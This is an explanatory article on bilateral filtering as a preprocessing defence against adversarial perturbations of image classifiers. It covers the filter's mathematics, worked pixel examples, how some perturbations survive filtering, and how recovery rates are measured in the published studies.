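# Bilateral filtering as a defence against adversarial images, and how reliably it restores the original label

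## Adversarial images and the idea of filtering them

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "zebra" or "stop sign". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, often invisible to people, computed to make the classifier give a wrong label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper to describe such images in neural networks, and researchers have since published many ways to make them and to defend against them.

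Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and clean the image before classification. One of these is the bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted by closeness in position and colour. This smooths flat areas while preserving strong edges. The filter succeeds on an adversarial image if it restores the original label, meaning the label the classifier gives the unperturbed image. This may differ from the true label, which is the correct class according to the dataset.

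### From gradient to perturbation

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. A loss function J measures the error as a single number, which is high when the correct class has a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The gradient of J with respect to the image gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases, and a single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

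Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its label, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. The attack changes every value by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

Their explanation of why such small changes are enough starts with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If the weights have average size m, changing each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by εmn. This effect grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is about 150,000, and with weights of equal size the aligned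 change moves the score almost 400 times as far as a typical random one. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen a difference between random and adversarial changes on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels running from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

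### Norms and pixel scales

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L-infinity limit lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Some attacks limit only the number of pixels changed (L0) and alter those few drastically. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three and caution that none measures human perception perfectly.

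The L2 and L-infinity norms depend on the scale of the pixel values, and papers use different scales. Dividing an L-infinity epsilon by the width of the scale and multiplying by 255 gives the limit in grey levels. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (Ratzlaff and Li, 2018), which tested the bilateral filter as a defence, allowed changes of up to 0.3 on images running from −1 to 1. That scale has width 2, so the limit is 0.3 / 2 × 255, or about 38 grey levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be about 77. Either figure is large by the standards of the time. A public contest in 2017 set limits between 4 and 16 levels, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018).

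The L2 norm also doubles when the scale doubles in width, and it grows with the size of the image. An FGSM change of 2 grey levels to every value of a 224-by-224 colour image has an L2 norm of about 3 on the scale from 0 to 1.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that spend a budget

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible images, where its label changes. Minimal-change attacks look for the nearest point across this boundary. Fixed-budget attacks raise the loss as much as they can within a limit, epsilon, on the size of the change, however far past the boundary that takes the image. A filter can more easily restore the original label when the image has barely crossed.

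Szegedy and colleagues' attack, L-BFGS, is named after a standard optimisation routine. It minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change to the image and the loss for a chosen wrong label, and searches for the weighting that gives the smallest change that yields that label. The method is slow. Kurakin and colleagues point out that its changes are so small that rounding the pixels to 8 bits can sometimes undo them.

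DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear around the current image, finds the nearest class boundary and moves the image straight to it. It repeats this until the label changes, then enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image past the boundary. On GoogLeNet, the average change was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, while FGSM needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of images.

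The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the squared distance from the original image plus a penalty that disappears once the wrong class's logit exceeds all the others by a margin κ. When κ is zero, the attack produces an image just past the decision boundary. A larger κ makes the error more confident but requires a larger change to the image, so a result against this attack is hard to interpret without the value of κ.

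FGSM is the simplest fixed-budget attack. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats it in smaller steps and clips the result to the allowed range after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that does the same from a random starting point within that range. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial images generated as it trains.

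Momentum FGSM adds a decaying sum of the earlier gradients to each step, which keeps the search direction steadier. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, designed it for transfer, the tendency of images made against one classifier to fool another. Images computed against the network Inception v3 fooled it every time, whether made with iterative FGSM or the momentum version. On a different network, Inception v4, the same iterative FGSM images succeeded 22.8% of the time and the momentum images 48.8%.

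Croce and Hein (2020) later introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and proposed it as a minimal test for any new defence. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a minimal-change attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs and no gradients. The mixture guards against gradient masking, where a defence looks strong because it spoils the gradients an attack uses, even though adversarial images still exist. Masking can arise by accident when a classifier is so confident that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. In one such case, Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which does not change the predicted labels, and PGD began to work. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and all but two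 had lower accuracy than the original papers had reported.

### What the attacker knows

An unaware attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier without the filter, but may know everything else, including every weight in the network. In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) give the realistic case of a company that downloads a public model and quietly puts a filter in front of it. An informed attacker knows the filter too and computes the perturbation against the filter and classifier together.

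Whether an attacker knows about the defence is separate from the more common distinction between white-box attackers, who have the model's weights, and black-box attackers, who do not. An evaluation can give the attacker the classifier's weights but no knowledge of the defence. Most of the early filtering results come from evaluations of this kind, and by 2018 Kurakin and colleagues had noted that preprocessing defences had failed once the attacker knew of them.

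### The early filters, 2016 to 2018

JPEG compression was among the first filters researchers tried. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) reasoned that natural images occupy a small region of the space of all possible images, that adversarial perturbations push an image out of this region, and that compression might pull it back. They attacked the network OverFeat with FGSM and saved the results as JPEG files at quality 75. Before the attack, the network's top label had an average probability of about 0.6. A change of 1 grey level cut that label's probability to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. At 5 and 10 grey levels, compression made almost no difference.

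As a control, they took the change that JPEG makes to each adversarial image, shuffled it across the pixels and added it back as noise of the same strength. The images stayed adversarial, so the effect of compression at 1 grey level depended on where its changes fell. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the benefit to suppressing high-frequency content, the detail that alternates over a few pixels.

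Smoothing filters act directly on that detail. Li and Li (2017) used an averaging filter, replacing each pixel with the mean of a 3-by-3 window. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tried rounding colours to fewer levels, median smoothing and non-local smoothing. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window, which removes isolated specks and keeps edges fairly sharp. Non-local smoothing searches a wider area for patches that resemble the one around a pixel and averages them.

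Xu and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs that the network MobileNet labelled correctly, so each photograph's original label was also its true label. They attacked these images without taking the filters into account. The table gives the share that MobileNet labelled correctly afterwards.

| Attack | Type | L2 size (scale 0 to 1) | No filter | 2×2 median | Non-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
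| FGSM | fixed budget | 3.01 | 1% | 22% | 10% |
| BIM | fixed budget | 1.41 | 0% | 28% | 25% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | minimal change | 1.91 | 0% | 81% | 82% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | minimal change | 1.03 | 3% | 84% | 86% |
| DeepFool | minimal change | 0.73 | 11% | 72% | 57% |

(Both Carlini-Wagner rows aim at the class the network considered least likely.)

The older, cruder attacks, FGSM and BIM, were thus harder to undo. Xu and colleagues suspected that this was because they make larger changes. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since the BIM images had been changed less than the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner images, yet filtering restored their original labels far less often. How far an image lies past the decision boundary probably matters too, since the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 99.7% on the BIM images and 81% on the Carlini-Wagner ones. Either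 smoothing filter also lowered MobileNet's accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images from 69.7% to 65.4%.

Xu and colleagues used these filters to detect attacks and did not recommend them as a defence on their own. The classifier labels each picture twice, once as received and once after filtering, and the detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. The total runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for complete and confident disagreement. The system rejects a picture if its total is above a threshold, chosen so that about 5% of ordinary pictures exceed it. It misses an attack if filtering leaves the wrong prediction unchanged. A detector that used the largest total from three filters caught 86% of successful attacks on ImageNet, but only 43% of the FGSM ones.

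Liang and colleagues built a similar detector and adjusted its strength to each image's entropy, a measure of how varied its pixel values are. The detector rounded simple images, such as handwritten digits, more coarsely because an attacker must change these images more to succeed. When attackers didn't know about the detector, it caught 95% of more than 21,000 adversarial images.

The 2017 contest tested defences against attacks by rival teams, who could neither see nor query the defences. The winning team trained a neural network to remove perturbations. Its entry correctly labelled about 95% of all adversarial images, but only 12% of those from the most damaging attack. All these results predate AutoAttack.

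### The assumption about noise and smoothness

These defences assume that natural images are piecewise smooth, meaning that colour varies slowly within a region such as a sky or a wall and changes sharply at the region's outline. They also assume that a perturbation resembles noise, rising and falling from one pixel to the next. Averaging within a region should then cancel the perturbation and keep the content. Ratzlaff and Li state these assumptions explicitly and chose a filter that stops averaging at edges because of them.

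The assumptions that natural images are smooth and that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise are both only roughly true. Fur, grass and fabric are not smooth, and classifiers use such texture, which may be part of the reason smoothing reduces accuracy on unperturbed pictures. Kurakin and colleagues observe that perturbations look like high-frequency noise to people, but that blurring often reveals substantial low-frequency components. These components keep the same sign over many neighbouring pixels, so a local average leaves them almost intact.

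## How the bilateral filter changes a perturbed image

The bilateral filter is older than research on adversarial images. In *A Gentle Introduction to Bilateral Filtering and its Applications*, Paris, Kornprobst and colleagues trace it to work by Aurich and Weule in 1995. Tomasi and Manduchi gave it its present name in *Bilateral Filtering for Gray and Color Images* (1998). They wanted to remove noise from photographs without blurring the outlines of objects.

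### The formula

For a pixel at position p, the filter's output is

BF(p) = (1/W) · Σ w(q) · I(q)

w(q) = exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−(I(q) − I(p))² / 2σᵣ²)

The sum runs over every pixel q in a window around p, including p itself. I(q) is the value of pixel q, w(q) is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Dividing by W makes the output an average, so a flat area keeps its brightness.

The first factor of the weight depends on ‖p − q‖, the distance between the two pixels in the image. The spatial width σₛ sets how quickly this factor falls with distance. It is 0.61 at σₛ, 0.14 at 2σₛ and 0.01 at 3σₛ. The second factor falls in the same way with the difference in brightness, at a rate set by the range width σᵣ. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a neighbour has a large weight only if it is both near and similar in brightness. The centre pixel always has weight 1.

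The spatial width is measured in pixels and the range width in the units of the pixel values. A range width of 0.1 is therefore about 26 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and about 13 if they run from −1 to 1.

In a colour image, I(q) is a triple of numbers and the difference is the distance between two colours, so a single weight applies to all three channels. Tomasi and Manduchi warn against filtering red, green and blue separately. In their photograph of a red jacket against a blue sky, a thin pink line ran along the boundary. Filtering the channels separately made the line more pronounced, while filtering them together shrank it.

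A Gaussian filter uses the same formula without the second factor. Its weights are the same everywhere in the image, which makes it linear, so filtering a perturbed image gives the filtered original plus the filtered perturbation. The bilateral filter is not linear, and its effect on a perturbation depends on the underlying image. A median filter outputs the value at a single position in the window instead of averaging, as Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) point out in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*.

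With a very large range width, all neighbours count as similar and the bilateral filter turns into a Gaussian one. Tomasi and Manduchi show this on a photograph with pixel values from 1 to 254. Range widths of 10 and 30 preserved the edges, while 100 and 300 gave almost plain blur at small spatial widths. But a larger spatial width does not always remove more detail. At a range width of 100, raising the spatial width from 3 pixels to 10 brought back detail that the narrower filter had removed. When the spatial width is large enough, a pixel's position hardly matters, so all pixels of the same brightness get nearly the same new brightness. This lowers the contrast and makes the picture hazy, but leaves its patterns in place.

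### A worked row of pixels

For example, a row of six pixels might have a dark side and a bright side, with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. An attacker alternately adds and subtracts 0.03, about 8 grey levels, so the row becomes 0.23, 0.17, 0.23, 0.77, 0.83, 0.77. The filter has a three-pixel window, σₛ = 1 and σᵣ = 0.1.

Pixel 2 has the value 0.17, and both its neighbours have the value 0.23. Each neighbour gets a spatial factor of 0.607 and a range factor of exp(−0.06² / 0.02) = 0.835, so its weight is 0.507. The output is

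(0.17 + 2 · 0.507 · 0.23) / (1 + 2 · 0.507) ≈ 0.200

which is the original value. Pixel 3 lies beside the edge. Its left neighbour again has weight 0.507, but its right neighbour, at 0.77, differs by more than five range widths and has a weight below one millionth. The output is

(0.23 + 0.507 · 0.17) / 1.507 ≈ 0.210

and a third of the perturbation remains. The filter has kept the edge sharp, but a pixel beside an edge has fewer neighbours to average with.

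The table compares this result with a Gaussian filter of the same spatial width and a median filter, both with three-pixel windows.

| | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Perturbed | 0.170 | 0.230 | 0.770 | 0.830 |
| Bilateral | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.790 | 0.800 |
| Gaussian | 0.203 | 0.362 | 0.638 | 0.797 |
| Median | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

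The Gaussian filter removes most of the perturbation but blurs the edge across several pixels. It would also blur the edge in the unperturbed row, giving pixel 3 a value of 0.364. Ratzlaff and Li show the same difference between filters on an adversarial photograph. A 3-by-3 averaging filter visibly blurred it, while a bilateral filter of the same size kept its edges. The median filter also keeps the edge in the row, but it turns the alternating perturbation into a uniform one on each side, leaving the dark side 0.03 too bright and the bright side 0.03 too dark.

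The near-perfect result at pixel 2 is partly luck, because the two neighbours together weigh 1.013, almost the same as the centre, so their errors nearly cancel its error. Real perturbations do not alternate in sign so regularly. If the signs were random and the changes small compared with the range width, a 3-by-3 window with σₛ = 1 would leave about 35% of the perturbation's strength in a flat area. Wider windows average over more pixels and leave less. Tomasi and Manduchi used a 23-by-23 window on a step of 100 grey levels with random noise of standard deviation 10. With a spatial width of 5 pixels and a range width of 50 levels, the filter smoothed both sides and kept the step sharp.

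### Perturbations that pass through

Suppose the attacker instead adds 0.03 to the whole dark side, giving 0.23, 0.23, 0.23, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. The filter now changes no pixel by more than a ten-millionth, because each pixel already equals the neighbours that have significant weight in its average. Tomasi and Manduchi prove that adding a constant to an image adds the same constant to the filtered image, because the range weights depend only on differences. In this row, pixels across the edge get so little weight that the rule effectively holds for each side separately.

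Most perturbations lie somewhere between these two extremes. For a wave in a flat area, with an amplitude much smaller than σᵣ, the three-pixel filter multiplies the amplitude by

(1 + 1.213 · cos(2π/T)) / 2.213

where T is the wavelength in pixels. About 18% of the wave survives at a wavelength of 3 pixels, 45% at 4, 73% at 6 and 93% at 12. This is why the low-frequency components that Kurakin and colleagues observed in adversarial perturbations matter. A larger spatial width removes longer waves, provided the range width lets the neighbours count, but it also removes more of the picture's own detail.

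Strong perturbations can also survive because the filter treats them as edges. This starts to happen when the attacker changes neighbouring pixels in opposite directions by more than about half the range width. With σᵣ = 0.1, less than 1% of an alternating change of 0.03 survives at a pixel like pixel 2, compared with 15% of a change of 0.05, 72% of a change of 0.10 and 97% of a change of 0.15. A change of 0.15 on this scale is about 38 grey levels, the limit Ratzlaff and Li allowed.

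Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, write that edge-preserving filters may also preserve structure within strong noise. A bilateral filter with a larger range width would remove a stronger perturbation but also blur the picture's weaker edges.

The range factor can fall further in colour images than in grey ones. If the attacker changes all three channels by 0.03 in the alternating pattern, the colour distance between neighbours is 0.06 · √3, or about 0.10, and the range factor drops from 0.835 to 0.58. The filter then brings pixel 2 back only to 0.195 in each channel. A range width that suits grey images can therefore be too small for colour ones.

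The bilateral filter is weak against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value. If one pixel in a row at 0.2 is raised to 0.9, it has no similar neighbours, so the bilateral filter leaves it at 0.9, while a median filter returns it to 0.2.

### How the output responds to a change in one pixel

A derivative describes the filter's effect on small changes more exactly. If the centre pixel's value changes slightly while its neighbours stay fixed, the response is the resulting change in the output divided by the change in the input. The filter shrinks the change if the response is below 1 and enlarges it if the response is above 1.

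Write the output as BF = N/W, where N = Σ w(q) · I(q). The centre's own weight is always 1, but each neighbour's weight depends on the centre's value. Differentiating the range factor gives

∂w(q)/∂I(p) = w(q) · (I(q) − I(p)) / σᵣ²

A neighbour's weight therefore rises as the centre moves towards its value. The derivatives of N and W follow, with both sums running over the neighbours:

∂N/∂I(p) = 1 + Σ w(q) · I(q) · (I(q) − I(p)) / σᵣ²

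∂W/∂I(p) = Σ w(q) · (I(q) − I(p)) / σᵣ²

The quotient rule says that the derivative of N/W is (∂N/∂I(p) − BF · ∂W/∂I(p)) / W. Putting in the two expressions and collecting terms gives

∂BF/∂I(p) = (1/W) · [1 + Σ w(q) · (I(q) − BF) · (I(q) − I(p)) / σᵣ²]

The part 1/W is the response of an average with fixed weights. The sum adds the effect of the changing weights.

In a flat area, every difference is zero, so the sum is zero. With the three-pixel filter, W is then 2.213 and the response is 0.45. Beside a hard edge, the neighbour across the edge no longer contributes, so W falls to 1.607 and the response rises to 0.62. For an isolated pixel, which differs greatly from all its neighbours, the response is 1.

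On a soft edge, where brightness rises over several pixels, the response can exceed 1. If the two neighbours lie 1.41 · σᵣ below and above the centre, the output equals the centre's value by symmetry. Each neighbour has weight 0.607 · exp(−1.41²/2) = 0.224, so W = 1.449. The sum is 2 · 0.224 · 1.41² = 0.892, and the response is (1 + 0.892) / 1.449, or about 1.31. With σᵣ = 0.1 and pixels of 0.359, 0.5 and 0.641, raising the middle one to 0.51 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.513.

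Each neighbour pulls the output towards its own value with a force proportional to its weight times its difference from the centre pixel. This pull grows with the difference up to one range width and then weakens, because the weight falls faster than the difference rises. If the centre pixel on a steep slope becomes brighter, the darker neighbour's pull therefore weakens and the brighter neighbour's pull strengthens. Paris and colleagues describe a related result by van de Weijer and van den Boomgaard, who found that the filter moves each pixel towards the nearest peak in the histogram of brightness around it. A pixel halfway up an edge lies between two peaks, so a small change in its brightness can determine which peak it moves towards.

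For symmetrical neighbours, the response exceeds 1 whenever they differ from the centre by more than σᵣ. With this window and spatial width, the response peaks at about 1.44, when the difference is 1.85σᵣ.

An attacker can do better by changing the neighbours as well. Adding a constant to all pixels adds that constant to the output, so the responses to the pixels in the window must sum to 1. On the soft edge above, the centre contributes 1.31, so each neighbour must contribute about −0.15, which means that raising a neighbour lowers the output. If the attacker raises the middle pixel by 0.03 and lowers both neighbours by 0.03, the output rises by 0.043. In the flat area, the filter almost removed this same alternating pattern.

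The filter therefore does not shrink every perturbation, although Stalder and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes an idealised filter that does. How often it fails to do so depends on the image. With σᵣ = 0.1, this happens only where brightness climbs by more than 26 grey levels from each pixel to the next, which is steep for a soft edge. With a smaller range width, it also happens on gentler slopes.

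Image-processing researchers called the same effect over-sharpening. Paris and colleagues report that Buades and colleagues proved that a filter closely related to the bilateral filter, with equal spatial weights inside a disc, can sharpen slopes that are steep compared with σᵣ/σₛ. Gentle shading can also break up into flat steps with false contours between them, which is called the staircase effect.

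### Repeated filtering and the loss of texture

A program can apply the filter repeatedly, computing new range weights from the smoothed values on each pass. As a perturbation shrinks, neighbouring pixels become more alike, so the next pass gives them more weight when averaging. Repetition also extends the filter's reach. Ten passes with a 3-by-3 window let a pixel influence others up to ten pixels away if a chain of similar pixels connects them.

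In the worked row, the three dark pixels start at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.23. The first pixel has only one neighbour because the row ends there. After one pass the values are 0.210, 0.200 and 0.210. After two they are 0.206, 0.205 and 0.206, and after three they are all 0.206. Further passes change almost nothing. Repeated filtering flattens a region to a single value, but any average shift in the perturbation remains. Here the dark side stays 0.006 too bright because the attacker raised two of its pixels and lowered only one.

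Repeated filtering also smooths the picture itself. Paris and colleagues note that it produces images that are almost constant within each region. Tomasi and Manduchi applied five passes to a colour photograph and got a cartoon-like picture that kept its edges and shadows but lost most of its shading. They thought one pass was probably enough for most purposes. Stalder and colleagues use between 10 and 100 passes in their defence. Most of their images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so after 100 passes only edges limit how far a pixel's influence can spread.

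Oh and colleagues tried a variant, described by Paris and colleagues, that filters the original image at every pass and uses the previous output only to compute the range weights. The weights become less noisy with each pass, but the smoothing does not build up as it does when each pass filters the previous output.

Even a single pass removes texture. If the values 0.23, 0.17, 0.23 were real stripes in a fabric, the filter would flatten them just as it flattens the perturbation, because its formula does not distinguish the two. When Tomasi and Manduchi filtered a photograph of onions with a spatial width of 3 pixels and a range width of 50 grey levels, the fine texture of the skins disappeared, but the shading and outlines stayed. Thin details can survive if they contrast with their surroundings. In another of their pictures, a kitten's whiskers stayed crisp although they were much thinner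 than the window, because the filter averaged the bright pixels of a whisker only with one another.

### Computing the filter

A program that follows the formula literally compares every pixel with every other, or about 2.5 billion pairs for a 224-by-224 image. Since distant pixels have almost no weight, programs usually ignore those more than about 2σₛ away. The number of weights to compute then grows with the number of pixels times σₛ², so a narrow filter needs far fewer. A 3-by-3 window on the same image needs about 450,000.

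Stalder and colleagues estimate that one pass over a colour image takes about 32 · K² · H · W arithmetic operations, where K is the width of the window and H and W are the height and width of the image. Ten passes over a 32-by-32 image took 3.58 million operations, about 0.2% of the 1.69 billion their smallest network needed to classify the same image.

Wide filters take more computation, and researchers have developed several faster methods. The table follows Paris and colleagues, where n is the number of pixels and R is the width of the pixel scale.

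| Method | Cost grows with | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, whole image | n² | impractical for large images |
| Direct, limited window | n · σₛ² | slow for wide filters |
| Columns first, then rows | n · σₛ | streaks in textured areas |
| Local histograms | n · log σₛ | filters colour channels separately |
| Bilateral grid | n + (n/σₛ²) · (R/σᵣ) | needs much memory for colour and narrow filters |

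The bilateral grid and the permutohedral lattice, the method Ratzlaff and Li chose, both treat each pixel of a colour image as a point in five-dimensional space, with two dimensions for position and three for colour. Dividing the position coordinates by σₛ and the colour coordinates by σᵣ turns the product of the two factors in the bilateral weight into a single Gaussian of the distance between two points. Neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of an edge lie far apart in this space. An ordinary Gaussian blur there, divided by the sum of the weights, gives the bilateral filter.

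The calculation has three steps. Splatting spreads each pixel's colour over the nearest points of a fixed lattice, giving closer points larger shares. Blurring averages each lattice point with its neighbours along each axis, using weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Slicing reads the blurred values back at each pixel's location, using the same shares as splatting. The program also sends the number 1 through all three steps for every pixel to get the total weight W for the final division.

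*Fast High-Dimensional Filtering Using the Permutohedral Lattice* (Adams, Baek and Davis, 2010) introduced a method that uses the permutohedral lattice to divide the space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. In five dimensions, each pixel contributes to the six corners of its simplex, whereas on a grid of cubes it would contribute to 2⁵ = 32 corners. The method was the first of its kind whose running time grew linearly with the number of pixels and polynomially with the number of dimensions.

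WarpConvNet's *Bilateral and Permutohedral Filters* (2026), a guide to a software library for graphics processors, reports timings for filtering a 512-by-512 colour image with a spatial width of 4 pixels. Direct filtering with 24 neighbours per pixel took about 3.3 seconds, compared with 63 milliseconds for a grid of cubes and 11 milliseconds for the permutohedral lattice. The direct time includes a general search for each pixel's neighbours, which a filter with a fixed window doesn't need, so the comparison overstates the advantage of the grid and lattice for small windows.

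The lattice gives only an approximation because, as Baek and Adams explain in *Some Useful Properties of the Permutohedral Lattice for Gaussian Filtering*, blurring at separate lattice points cannot reproduce a Gaussian exactly. Adams and colleagues report an accuracy above 45 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4 grey levels if the measure is the usual peak signal-to-noise ratio. WarpConvNet reports errors of 10 to 20% for its own grid and lattice versions, apparently on a different measure.

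Ratzlaff and Li also chose the lattice because it is differentiable, so a program can compute how the classifier's loss changes with each input pixel through both the filter and the network. The filter can then serve as the network's first layer, and training can adjust the filter's widths along with the network's weights. The direct formula is also differentiable, as the derivation above shows, so the lattice's advantage over it is speed.

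Baek and Adams show that splatting, blurring and slicing are all linear in the values that pass through them, which makes it easy to differentiate with respect to those values. In a bilateral filter, however, a pixel's colour also affects its location in the five-dimensional space, and therefore the weights, so a correct gradient must include both effects. The splatting shares change linearly with location inside each simplex, so the gradient through the locations exists except at the boundaries between simplices. A program that treats the locations as fixed leaves this part out. On the soft edge above, with the direct formula, the same omission would give a response of 0.69 instead of 1.31 at the centre, and +0.15 instead of −0.15 for each neighbour. An attacker who relied on that gradient would therefore change the neighbours in the wrong direction.

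## Measuring how often the original label comes back

Papers on filtering defences use "success" for several quantities whose values can differ widely. For one attack on one classifier, Ratzlaff and Li report 97.5% by one measure and 63.1% by another.

### What counts as success

The recovery rate is the share of successful adversarial images that get their original label back after filtering. If f(x) is the label the classifier gives to an image x, x′ is the adversarial version of the image and F is the filter, then

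recovery rate = #{f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(F(x′)) = f(x)} / #{f(x′) ≠ f(x)}

where # counts images. The true label plays no part. If the classifier took a wolf for a husky before the attack, the filter succeeds by bringing back "husky".

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, defined a closely related measure, the destruction rate, to study whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the prints with a phone. The destruction rate covers only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and is the share of these that it labels correctly again after the transformation. The original label of these images is also the true label, so the destruction rate is the recovery rate restricted to images the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

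Both rates exclude images on which the attack failed to fool the network, because including them would count labels that never changed as recoveries by the filter. Weak attacks often fail. In the same 2016 paper, FGSM with an epsilon of 2 grey levels only halved the accuracy of Inception v3, so about half of the images the network had labelled correctly kept their true label.

Rounding can inflate the figure too. An attack computes pixel values as decimals, and saving the image rounds them to whole grey levels. *Determining Sequence of Image Processing Technique (IPT) to Detect Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that many images from DeepFool and other low-distortion attacks no longer fool the classifier after rounding. Its main test excludes these images, but its headline score of above 90% for these attacks counts them as successes for the defence. A fair test of a filter uses only adversarial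 images that still fool the classifier after being saved.

Many papers instead report accuracy, the share of images given their true label. Accuracy after filtering includes the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so even a perfect filter would normally score no higher than the classifier does on clean images. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) marks this ceiling with a dotted line on its plots. Two of its transformations let a ResNet-50 network label 30 to 40% of adversarial images correctly. This is low, but the shortfall is smaller when measured against the ceiling, which is well below 100%.

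Top-1 accuracy requires the true label to have the highest score, while top-5 accuracy requires it to be among the five highest. Top-5 accuracy is common on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include many similar breeds of dog, but it is a poor test of recovery from minimal-change attacks. DeepFool stops just past the boundary where the original class and the wrong class have equal scores, so the original label is normally still in second place, and the image would count as recovered under top-5 accuracy even without filtering.

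The most lenient measure is the share of images that lose the adversarial label after filtering, whatever label replaces it. This is of some use to a defender, because an attacker who wants a stop sign to pass for a speed limit sign gains little if the classifier labels it a mailbox. But an attacker who only wants an error succeeds with any wrong label, and a filter that turned every image into a grey blur would score close to 100%.

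A filter that runs on every incoming image also changes unattacked images, so reports of the recovery rate should also give the filter's effect on accuracy for those images.

### The 2018 results on ImageNet

Ratzlaff and Li attacked Inception V3, Inception-ResNet V2 and ResNet V2, three networks trained on ImageNet. The attacker did not know about the filter. Fixed-budget attacks could change each pixel value by up to about 38 grey levels.

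In their first experiment, they tuned the filter by hand for each image. The window could be 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, and the spatial width and range width could each be 0.5, 1 or 3. The table gives the recovery rate, which is the percentage of images that got their original label back.

| Attack | Inception V3 | Inception-ResNet V2 | ResNet V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.0 | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| Momentum FGSM | 97.5 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
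| DeepFool | 98.8 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.1 |
| L-BFGS | 97.8 | 95.1 | 98.0 |

In the second experiment, a small neural network predicted the filter's parameters from each image. The next table gives the results in per cent, with Inception V3 before the slash and Inception-ResNet V2 after it.

| Images | Off the adversarial label | Recovery, top-5 | Accuracy, top-5 | Accuracy, top-1 |
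|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 95.0 / 91.1 | 89.6 / 86.7 | 71.7 / 73.1 |
| FGSM | 95.9 / 93.1 | 89.0 / 87.2 | 84.0 / 83.1 | 71.0 / 70.1 |
| PGD | 98.0 / 98.0 | 90.7 / 87.1 | 86.3 / 82.8 | 71.6 / 70.8 |
| Momentum FGSM | 96.4 / 94.3 | 79.1 / 75.3 | 74.6 / 71.7 | 63.1 / 60.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 94.1 / 97.8 | 89.1 / 87.8 | 84.1 / 83.6 | 71.1 / 70.3 |
| DeepFool | 95.3 / 92.0 | 90.3 / 85.0 | 85.2 / 85.6 | 70.1 / 70.5 |
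| L-BFGS | 96.2 / 95.3 | 81.3 / 80.8 | 76.7 / 77.0 | 64.2 / 65.0 |

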